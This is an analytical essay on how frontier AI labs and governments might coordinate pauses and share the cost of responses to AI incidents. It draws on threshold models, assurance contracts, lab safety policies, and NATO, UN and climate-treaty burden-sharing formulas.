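How far a pause spreads can depend on which lab starts it. In an invented case, five labs are considering a pause. Each lab is weighted by its share of the five labs' combined computing power, and joins once the total weight of the labs already pausing reaches its threshold.

| Lab | Weight | Threshold, original case | Threshold, B more cautious | Threshold, A and E swapped |
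|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Who pauses** | | All five | Only A | Only E |

In the original case, A pauses first, and its weight of 0.30 is enough for B to join. Their combined weight of 0.55 is enough for C, and the new total of 0.75 is enough for D. That raises the total to 0.90, which exactly meets E's threshold. If B's threshold rises to 0.35, A's weight is too low for B to join, and the other labs' thresholds are even higher, so A pauses alone. If A and E swap thresholds instead, E pauses first, but its weight of 0.10 is too low for any other lab to join.

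The failure caused by B's caution would be easy to repair. If E were persuaded to pause, A and E together would have 0.40, which is enough for B, and C and D would follow. A and E are therefore a tipping set, even though E is the smallest and most reluctant lab. The failure caused by the swap is harder to repair, because rivals may be too small to bring in a large lab with a high threshold. A now requires 0.90, but the other four labs add up to only 0.70, so A would not join even if they all paused.

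Amodei thinks a company does more to move its rivals towards better practices when it leads the industry, though it still has some influence when it doesn't.

### Conditional promises and assurance contracts

In the case where B is more cautious, all five labs would accept a pause that included everyone, but they fail to reach one because each waits for the others. They could avoid this with public conditional commitments, in which each lab makes a binding promise to pause if labs with enough weight to meet its threshold also pause. Anyone could then add up the promises and find that all five can be kept at once, so the labs could pause on the same day. In the model, F(x) = x at both 0.30 and 1, and the promises take the labs directly to 1.

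The same promises would not help after the swap, because A's condition is impossible to meet. Without A, the labs other than D have only 0.55, which is too little for D. Without D, C sees only 0.35 and drops out, and then B does too. Conditional promises can get labs to join when they are only waiting for each other, but they can't reduce how much participation a lab requires before it joins.

John Schulman gave a related reason for signing the July 2026 employees' statement. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Published promises help create common knowledge.

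*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a permanent register of conditional plans for emergencies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. It could keep sensitive filings confidential, and participants might post bonds that they would lose if their trigger occurred and they failed to act. The register would be most useful for responses that must begin within hours, when there is no time to negotiate. Triggers would be harder to write for unforeseen dangers.

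Unlike a set of separate promises, an assurance contract binds those who sign only if enough others sign. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. In the assurance game described earlier, an actor that joins loses 5 units if any other actor stays out. An actor that signs an assurance contract gains 5 if all five sign and loses nothing if they don't. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying signers a small amount if too few actors sign, so that signing is worthwhile even for an actor that expects the contract to fail.

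Such a contract can also help in a prisoner's dilemma with five actors, where each joiner gives up 5 and produces 2 for everyone. If the contract needs all five signatures, any refusal ends the deal, so each actor gets 5 by signing and nothing by refusing. If it needs only three, three actors sign and end up with 1 each, while the two that stay out get 6 each.

This seems to favour requiring everyone to join, but the requirement may not be believable. If one actor refuses, the other four can still get 3 each by going ahead without it, which is better than nothing, and the one that refused gets 8. An actor that expects the others to go ahead will therefore refuse. Setting the minimum too high gives every actor a veto that some will use, although setting it too low encourages free riding.

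### The Paris Agreement and the test-ban treaty

Governments build this kind of contract into treaties that take effect only after enough states have ratified them. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Under these conditions, neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could bring the agreement into force alone, and no single country could block it. China and the United States joined on the same day in September 2016, and the European Union took the total past 55% a month later. The agreement took effect that November, less than a year after governments had adopted it.

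The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never taken effect. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India. A treaty that needs this many ratifications can easily fail even when almost every state is willing. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify is about 10%.

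The contrast exaggerates the merits of the Paris formula, because joining Paris also demanded much less of countries. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, whereas a nuclear power that ratifies the test ban gives up an important way of developing weapons. Still, the test ban's list would have caused trouble even for an undemanding treaty, since any of the 44 countries on it could hold up the treaty for unrelated reasons.

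For AI, the better rule depends on how the participants' efforts combine. Among the five invented labs, a Paris-style rule requiring three labs and 55% of the computing power could take effect even if any one lab, including A, stayed out. That would suit a fund for defences against AI-enabled attacks, where every contribution helps. It would be much worse for protecting model weights if the absent lab was the careless one. A list of required members makes sense there, as long as it is short and includes only labs whose absence would defeat the purpose.

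### Hidden thresholds and cheap statements

Any outcome is easy to explain afterwards by choosing thresholds that fit it. Testing the view requires knowing the thresholds in advance, which is possible in a laboratory. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), asked 44 students how much they would pay into a common fund for each average amount that the others might pay. About half would pay more as the others paid more, about 30% would pay nothing whatever the others paid, and 14% would pay more up to a point and then less.

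The experiment supports the idea that many people cooperate conditionally, but the last group doesn't fit the simple model, in which an extra joiner never makes anyone less willing to join. A lab might behave like this group if it slowed down while a few rivals did, then found that it could gain most by speeding up after all of them had stopped. Students playing for small sums are also a poor guide to how much a company would give up.

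Frontier labs have not answered a questionnaire like this, and they have reasons to be vague. A lab that would pause alone may say it will pause only if others do, to get its rivals to pause too. One that would never pause may promise to follow so that others will go first. Mengesha argues that companies also resist defining their triggers clearly because unclear ones preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

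Public statements give little help in finding thresholds, because they require so little of those who make them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, when about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. These shares are rough, since the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies.

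Mowshowitz credits the wording for this breadth of support. The statement did not ask for a slowdown, used the word "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about how great the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, criticised it as too soft for the same reasons. In threshold terms, the drafters got more people to join by asking less of them. That was sensible for a petition, but the signatures are very weak evidence of who would join a response that required sacrifices.

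Labs would learn more about each other from acts that outsiders can check. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A pause that evaluators could confirm to other labs would count towards those labs' thresholds for joining, unlike an essay or a post.

The spread of lab safety policies is better evidence for the threshold view than the petition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. But pressure from governments, rather than Anthropic's example, could explain much of the spread, because 16 AI companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies. Publishing a policy is also much easier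 than obeying it when it requires a company to stop.

### Competitor clauses and cascades that run backwards

Actors that join because others have joined may also leave when others leave, which Granovetter called a "reverse bandwagon". Suppose all five invented labs are pausing, with the same thresholds as in the original case. If E resumes training, enough labs are still pausing to meet the thresholds of the other four, so they stay. If B resumes instead, too few are pausing to meet E's threshold, so E resumes too, followed by D and then C. Only A is still pausing.

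The record of departures from treaties is mixed. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force each time because the requirement that its members account for at least 55% of global emissions applies only to its entry into force. Russia, however, justified withdrawing its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by pointing out that the United States had never ratified it, though it said it would still refrain from testing as long as the United States did.

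Some labs have written conditions for retreat into their safety policies. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company set itself four conditions:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
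- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because rivals and governments would know that something had changed and could object. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total risk and a third even less. Several labs could therefore lower their safeguards, each with a reasonable argument, and together make the world much less safe. One careless competitor is also enough to trigger the clause. If all five invented labs had clauses like this, E's departure could release the other four, which would have stayed in the threshold example.

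Anthropic's clause has changed more. Williams and Freund trace it from 2023, when a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened the clause, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

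Anthropic's older policy committed it to strong future safeguards but let it weaken them if others did not match them. The third version, released in February 2026, starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing protections but removed language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned some earlier commitments, including protecting model weights from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

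Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, makes three promises that depend on competitors, and each implies a different threshold. Two of them could require a delay. These two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic would need evidence of | What it promises | Who must act first |
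|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead | Nobody |
| All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary | All of them |
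| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | One competitor |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race and even one serious rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation. If every lab adopted the same rules, a close race could leave each waiting for the others to be careful first, even though all would be willing to be careful if the others were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The policy allows it to be more cautious than it has promised, and its November training delay, which Amodei described as voluntary, suggests that it sometimes will be.

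Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful lab can make things worse by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, although readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

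Critics worry about how other labs will respond. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first", and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. Williams and Freund share some of this concern, because many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without copying the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. But Williams and Freund still prefer an honest policy to promises that a company would break under pressure. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

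OpenAI, at least, did not use the excuse in the months that followed. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its own framework as the foundation of its approach, and in August the company followed that framework when it slowed work on Astra. This evidence covers only one lab over half a year, and the harder test will come when a competitor gains a clear advantage by cutting corners.

A conditional policy can also begin with a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. This settles who goes first and lets the United States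 resume if nobody follows. But it uses up part of the American lead before anyone knows how China will respond, and it uses up more the longer the talks last.

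## The view that the most capable should carry the most

In the threshold model, every lab that joins does the same thing by pausing. But most joint responses also need money, engineers and computing power, which actors have in very different amounts. On the second view of who joins, the actors with the greatest capacity to contribute carry most of the burden. Economists have predicted that self-interested states will act this way, and diplomats have used the idea as a principle for burden-sharing rules, the formulas that divide the burden among participants.

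### Why the largest ally tends to overpay

In the early 1960s the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member, though the European members were much closer to the Soviet Union. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that national interest was enough to explain this, which some people put down to American moral superiority. An ally pays the whole cost of each unit of defence it adds but gets only part of the benefit, so it stops adding too soon. An ally that values defence less stops even sooner, and adds none if the others already provide enough for it.

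Suppose two allies share a total defence G. Each values it at 2a√G, where a measures how much that ally cares about defence, and each pays 1 for every unit it supplies itself. One more unit is then worth a/√G to an ally, which falls as G grows. An ally acting alone buys until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a/√G = 1, so G = a²

If the larger ally has a = 3, it wants a total of 9 units, while the smaller, with a = 2, wants only 4. Once the larger has supplied 9, another unit is worth about 0.67 to the smaller ally and costs it 1, so the smaller supplies nothing. A fairer split, with 4 units from the smaller ally and 5 from the larger, would not last, because the smaller would gain by cutting back and the larger would make up the difference.

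The total is also much too low. A unit of defence protects both allies, so it is worth buying as long as its combined value to them, 3/√G + 2/√G, is at least 1, which holds up to G = 25.

In this theory, a "larger" participant is one that values the good more. It is usually also bigger in size, but not always. A small lab whose systems are under attack may care more about a fix than a big lab whose systems are safe.

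Olson and Zeckhauser described two situations in which small allies contribute more than this. In an all-out war, allies might not cut back when others do more. Britain, for example, kept up its effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew. Allies also contribute more when they get something for themselves. Portugal raised troops to fight an independence movement in Angola, and the troops incidentally strengthened NATO. Similarly, a lab that improves its security protects its own trade secrets, so it is less tempted to free ride on security than on a common fund.

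The evidence from 1964 fitted the theory moderately well. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%. Larger members of the United Nations likewise paid more of what they owed.

The most persuasive result came from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, for which members had agreed to pay fixed percentages of the construction cost. Here the correlation between income and the share of income spent was −0.54, so smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income. Part of the reason may be that the depots were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, most of which were smaller members.

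### Where NATO stopped fitting the theory

Later data gave the theory less support. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu found almost no evidence that rich allies bore part of poor allies' share of the burden between 1999 and 2009, though they found some for 2010. They also found that after 2002, what allies paid did not match what they stood to gain from the alliance.

These tests compare countries that differ in many other ways, including their history and their enemies, so a correlation with size can neither prove nor rule out free riding. More recent studies test whether an ally spends less when the others spend more, and most have found that it does. Some don't account for how heavily a country's budget depends on its budget a year earlier. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, ask how much the allies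 free ride, which is harder to establish than whether they do.

Whether the most capable carry the most also depends on what counts as a contribution. *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (Kim and Sandler, 2024) adds foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending, on the grounds that both can calm conflicts that would affect NATO. An ally with a small army and a large aid budget looks much better on this measure.

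By 2025 the United States, NATO's largest member, no longer spent the largest share of its GDP on defence. It spent 3.19%, less than Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the American share had fallen from 3.71% in 2014, while the allies nearest Russia had raised theirs. In dollars, the United States still accounted for 59% of the alliance's spending.

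Olson and Zeckhauser could explain this, since they expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more. But a theory in which the "larger" ally can be either the richest or the most frightened is as hard to refute as the threshold view. The narrower claim that actors with more at stake do more, and that the total still falls short, seems to hold.

Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea of a "privileged group" to AI. Members of such a group have enough resources, and stand to gain enough, to provide a public good whatever others do. Great powers might improve AI safety this way by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. They could also do harm, since if each decides alone, they may provoke one another into racing faster.

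### How an agreed rule could leave both allies better off

Without an agreement, the larger ally in the example contributes 9 and gets a benefit of 18, for a net benefit of 9. The smaller ally contributes nothing and gets 12. If they agreed to contribute 25 in total, their benefits would be 30 and 20, and their combined net benefit would rise from 21 to 25.

If the allies divided the cost in proportion to their benefits, the larger would pay 60% of every unit and the smaller 40%. Both would then want the same total of 25, with the larger paying 15 and the smaller 10. But the smaller ally would refuse, because its net benefit would be 10, less than the 12 it had by free riding.

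The larger ally could threaten to provide nothing if the smaller one refuses. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such threats were rarely believable, since the larger ally would lose most by carrying them out. The smaller ally will therefore pay at most 8 of the 25, and the larger gains as long as it pays less than 21. So in any voluntary deal, the larger ally pays at least 68% of the cost for 60% of the benefit. This gives the most capable a selfish reason to accept more than a proportional share.

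An agreed rule also saves time. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Thomas Schelling's proposal that allies fix their percentage shares and leave the total open. A country with a 10% share then gets ten units of defence for the price of one. Labs and governments could fix their shares of the response to an AI emergency before anyone knew the total cost, so they would not have to haggle while a system was spreading.

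### The UN, NATO and climate formulas

The most detailed working formula is the one for the UN's regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's percentage for 2025 to 2027, broadly according to its capacity to pay. It starts from gross national income, averaged over three and six years so that one unusual year matters less, and makes a deduction for debt. Poorer countries then get a discount. If a country's income per head, y, is below the average for all members, Y, only part of its income counts:

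counted income = income × [1 − 0.8 × (1 − y/Y)]

A country with half the average income per head has 60% of its income counted, and richer members make up the difference. The scale also limits each member's share to between 0.001% and 22% of the budget, with a maximum of 0.01% for each of the least developed countries.

The United States is the only member at the ceiling. China pays 20.004%, Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%, while more than two dozen states pay the minimum. A state that pays the minimum contributes $1 for every $22,000 the United States pays.

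NATO's formula sets a spending rate for each country rather than dividing a fixed bill. In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), the allies committed to spending 5% of GDP a year by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related investments such as protecting critical infrastructure. If one ally falls short, the others' rates stay the same and the alliance spends less in total. The allies will review the target in 2029. According to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said they would never have reached it without pressure from President Trump, which suggests that a formula based on capacity does not enforce itself.

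Progress is uneven. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expected five allies to meet the 3.5% guideline in 2026 and 17 to meet the 1.5% guideline. Slovenia, at 1.61%, would still be below the 2% target NATO set in 2014, according to the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026).

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. A country may be expected to do more because it caused more of the problem or because it is better able to deal with it, but the convention has no formula for weighing the two. In 1997 Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among industrialised countries according to their historical contribution to warming, but governments did not adopt the idea.

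The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave binding targets only to a fixed list of industrialised countries. China, which was not on the list, became the world's largest emitter about a decade later. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Paris Agreement still holds that more capable countries should do more, but it has no such list and lets each country choose its own target. The UN scale for members' dues avoids the problem of an outdated list because the General Assembly recalculates it every three years.

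### Five ways to divide a bill of 100

The same lab can owe very different amounts depending on the rule. Suppose three labs must pay for a joint response that costs 100. Lab A holds 60% of their combined computing power, B holds 30% and C holds 10%. B caused the incident.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Capacity | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Capacity above an exemption of 10 | 71 | 29 | 0 |
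| Responsibility | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Half capacity, half responsibility | 30 | 65 | 5 |

Equal shares require no data, which helps in an emergency, but C pays six times as much as A per unit of computing power. The capacity rule removes this difference. The exemption goes further by ignoring each lab's first 10 points, so A has 50 of the remaining 70, B has 20 and C has none. This resembles the UN's relief for poor countries, and it would stop cost from keeping small labs out.

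Lab A can fairly object that under both capacity rules it pays at least twice as much as Lab B, which caused the incident. Charging B for everything meets this objection and gives every lab a reason to be careful. But it also gives labs a reason to hide their part in an incident, and B may not have 100 to pay. The rule also doesn't work in the first hours. After the attack on Hugging Face, days passed before anyone could have charged OpenAI.

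A mixed rule can avoid the delay if the labs pay in two stages. They could first advance 60, 30 and 10 according to capacity. Once investigators found B responsible, B would repay 30 to A and 5 to C, which gives the division in the table's last row. B would still have some reason to conceal its role, though less than if it had to pay the whole bill.

None of these rules ensures that a lab will pay voluntarily. If the response is worth 62 to each lab, A is better off with no response than paying 71, and B is better off with none than paying 65 or 100. Only equal shares and plain capacity leave all three labs better off than they would be with no response, and even under those two rules each lab would be tempted to free ride.

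### What should count as capacity in AI

National income works fairly well as a measure of capacity for the UN because its members pay in money. A response to an AI incident may also need computing power, security expertise or control over chips, and different actors hold each of these.

Computing power is the most natural measure for a pause or a shutdown. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Its list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be rather different. On these figures, the two countries would pay about 90% of a bill divided by computing power, compared with 42% of the UN budget. The United States would also pay five times as much as China, whereas their UN shares are almost equal. China would therefore probably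 prefer computing power as the measure, while the United States would probably prefer income.

Among companies, it is hard to decide whether to charge the owner or the user of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from cloud providers. If the owner is charged, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would pay, and they can switch the machines off but may know little about what a customer's model is doing. If the user is charged, the lab that chose to train the model would pay. Charging both would count the same machines twice.

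Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, but it can be a poor guide to a company's role in AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, while OpenAI had about $13 billion. A rule based on total revenue would have charged Alphabet about 30 times as much, although both were frontier developers. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but Alphabet would then have to decide how much of its search revenue to count as AI revenue. A fast-growing lab can also have large sales but no profit to pay with.

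Security skill may matter most during an incident, but it is the hardest capability to measure. A rule that set contributions by computing power or revenue would have ranked Hugging Face near the bottom, although the company contained the July attack by itself. A sensible agreement might ask such a company for engineers and charge it little or nothing.

Control of chips gives another ranking. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The Netherlands pays 1.298% of the UN budget, and Taiwan isn't a member and so has no rate. Both could do a great deal to slow the building of new data centres over months or years, but almost nothing about a system already running on existing chips.

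It therefore seems better to use a separate measure for each kind of contribution than to combine them all into one index. Financial contributions could be based on income or revenue, while the duty to act would fall on whoever controls the means to act. One actor can do the work and another ultimately pay for it, as in the 1991 Gulf War, when some states sent troops and others sent money.

### Gaming, control and weak links

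Actors that pay according to a measure have a reason to manipulate it. NATO has had trouble even with figures as simple as defence spending. DW reports that ten allies filed 2025 figures between 2.00 and 2.05% of GDP, just above the target then in force. ICDS's revised figures, which use actual rather than planned spending, put three of the ten below that target: Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%. Those governments may simply have spent less than they intended. Under the new target, the 1.5% guideline covers a looser category of spending than the 3.5% one and offers more room for relabelling, which may be one reason why so many more allies already meet it.

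Labs would have similar opportunities. A lab could rent computing power through a subsidiary. It could also report ordinary product security, or safety research that mainly makes its own models more capable, as its contribution to the common effort.

The UN limits manipulation by averaging income over several years and requiring "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could similarly check a lab's figures. A rule can also tolerate some error. Albania's revised figure was about a quarter below the one it filed, and an error that large by any one lab would not change the order in which A, B and C pay. Small errors matter more near a threshold such as the exemption, because a lab just above it gains by appearing slightly smaller, but they matter less there than at NATO's 2% line. The exemption charges a lab only for what it has above 10.

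A harder objection is that the largest contributor will want to be in charge. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that some allies supply extra forces in return for influence over policy. Allies that get the policy they want then value the alliance more and contribute even more, while those that gave up influence contribute less. In an AI emergency, the largest contributor might be a frontier lab with commercial reasons for wanting a rival's model shut down, or a government that wants to inspect foreign data centres.

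One way to limit the largest contributor's influence is to cap how much any member may pay. Olson and Zeckhauser worried in 1966 that the American share threatened the UN's independence, and a 22% ceiling now limits the UN's dependence on any one member. However, less capable members have to make up the difference. Another way is to separate votes from payment. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly whatever it pays, but at the International Monetary Fund votes largely follow contributions, and the United States can block major decisions alone.

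Separating them does not remove the large payer's influence, because that payer can still pay late or threaten to stop. The UN resolution urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions", which suggests that some do not always do so. For AI incidents, some extra influence for large contributors is probably unavoidable. An agreement could still keep them from judging their own rivals, for instance by leaving the decision to shut down a model to people who do not work for any frontier lab.

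The last objection is that in weakest-link problems, where safety depends on the weakest participant, asking the most capable to do the most directs effort to where it is least useful. If lab C is careless with its model weights, extra guards at lab A won't help. The same is true of states. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names differences in countries' capacity to govern AI as an obstacle to cooperation, and a country that can't inspect its own data centres could become the place where a runaway system survives.

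This is a good argument against having the most capable do all the work themselves, but not against making them pay for it. A and B could pay to protect C's weights, as rich countries paid for poorer ones to comply with the Montreal Protocol. If the three labs' models are equally dangerous, money spent on C protects all three labs until C is as secure as the next weakest lab.

Rival labs would find this awkward because C would have to let outsiders examine its defences and A would be subsidising a competitor. C might also neglect its security in the hope that A would pay. To reduce that temptation, the labs could require C to pay for a basic standard of security itself and share only the cost above it. A lab that can't afford the basic standard would still need help.

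## The view that reluctant actors must be paid or penalised

Even with a fair formula for sharing the burden, each participant is better off if the others carry it all. The third view is that such actors join only when somebody changes what they gain by joining or lose by staying out. Mancur Olson called this kind of reward or penalty a selective incentive, because it depends on whether the actor takes part. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups rarely act in their common interest without one. He noticed that successful American lobbies usually gave their members other benefits besides lobbying. Doctors who stayed out of the American Medical Association still benefited from its lobbying, but only members got its journal and its help with malpractice suits.

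### How large a coalition can hold together by itself

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett worked out how much states can cooperate without payments or penalties. He used a test from the economics of cartels, in which a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the earlier five-actor example, an actor that contributes gives up 5, and each of the five actors gains 2. Suppose that members of a coalition do whatever is best for the coalition. A coalition of two would do nothing, because each contribution would bring the pair only 4. In a coalition of three, all would contribute, because each contribution would bring the members a total of 6.

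| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | – | – |

Only the coalition of three is stable. A member that leaves loses 1, because the other two stop contributing, and an outsider that joins reduces its own payoff from 6 to 3. A member of a coalition of four or five gains 3 by leaving, because the others keep contributing. Full participation therefore needs a penalty or payment worth more than 3 to each actor.

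Barrett also found that an agreement can attract many members mainly when it achieves little. If each contribution in the example were worth 1.1 to each actor instead of 2, acting would be worthwhile only if all five did it, so all five would join and each would gain 0.5. If each contribution were worth 4, two actors would be enough. The other three would leave the work to them, although each of the five would gain 15 if all joined. A joint response to an AI incident might be worth a great deal, so this result suggests that few actors would join one.

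Even the coalition of three is fragile, because it depends on the last two members stopping if the third leaves. If they carried on, the third would get 4 by leaving but only 1 by staying. The other members of the Paris Agreement did not stop when the United States left.

The three members could try paying the two outsiders to join. Each outsider would want slightly more than 3, which would cost each member about 2. The members would still end up with about 3 each instead of 1, but any of them could then do better by dropping out. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that countries can enlarge a coalition with such side payments only if some of them have committed to staying in.

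Another difference is that a payment must go to everyone who accepts the offer, while a threatened penalty costs little if everyone complies. The sociologist Pamela Oliver concluded in 1980 that rewards work best when a few contributors are enough, and penalties when nearly everyone has to take part. For AI incidents, that would mean offering a prize to the lab that finds a way to disable a runaway agent, and penalising labs that guard their model weights badly.

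### What people do when they can punish free riders

A purely selfish person would not pay to punish a free rider, since everyone else would share the benefit. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people do it anyway in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round, to keep or to put into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

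The students played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra stage, in which they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points cost more.

Students punished free riders often, and contributions rose sharply. In groups that kept the same members, about half the students contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while more than 80% contributed everything in the last round with it. Contributions also rose, but by less, in groups whose members changed every round, where students could not expect to benefit later if someone they punished began to contribute more.

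In the early rounds, punishment destroyed more than the extra contributions produced. The stable groups saw a net gain only later, when the threat of punishment was mostly enough to sustain contributions. An AI emergency that lasts a few days may end before penalties produce a net benefit, unless labs and states have already learned to expect them.

Later experiments are closer to the position of states, which can retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let people retaliate against those who punished them, they did so after about a quarter of punishments. People became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a punishment experiment in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished those who had contributed more than they had, and punishment did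 little to raise cooperation. Penalties seem to work well among people who agree on what counts as free riding and cannot easily take revenge, which describes labs under one government better than it describes the United States and China.

### The ozone treaty, climate clubs and sanctions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both penalties and payments. Members had to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting to them. The restrictions also covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out.

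In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the UN did. The richer countries split the fund's cost in proportion to their UN dues.

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best real case for this view, but countries were easier to bring into it than they would be for an AI agreement. The US government estimated that the benefits to the United States were more than a hundred times the cost, so the country had reason to act whatever others did. Companies also found substitutes for the chemicals fairly quickly. Incentives were needed only for countries that had less to gain or could not afford to comply. A frontier lab that stops training may lose its place in the market, and it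 has no substitute for a more capable model.

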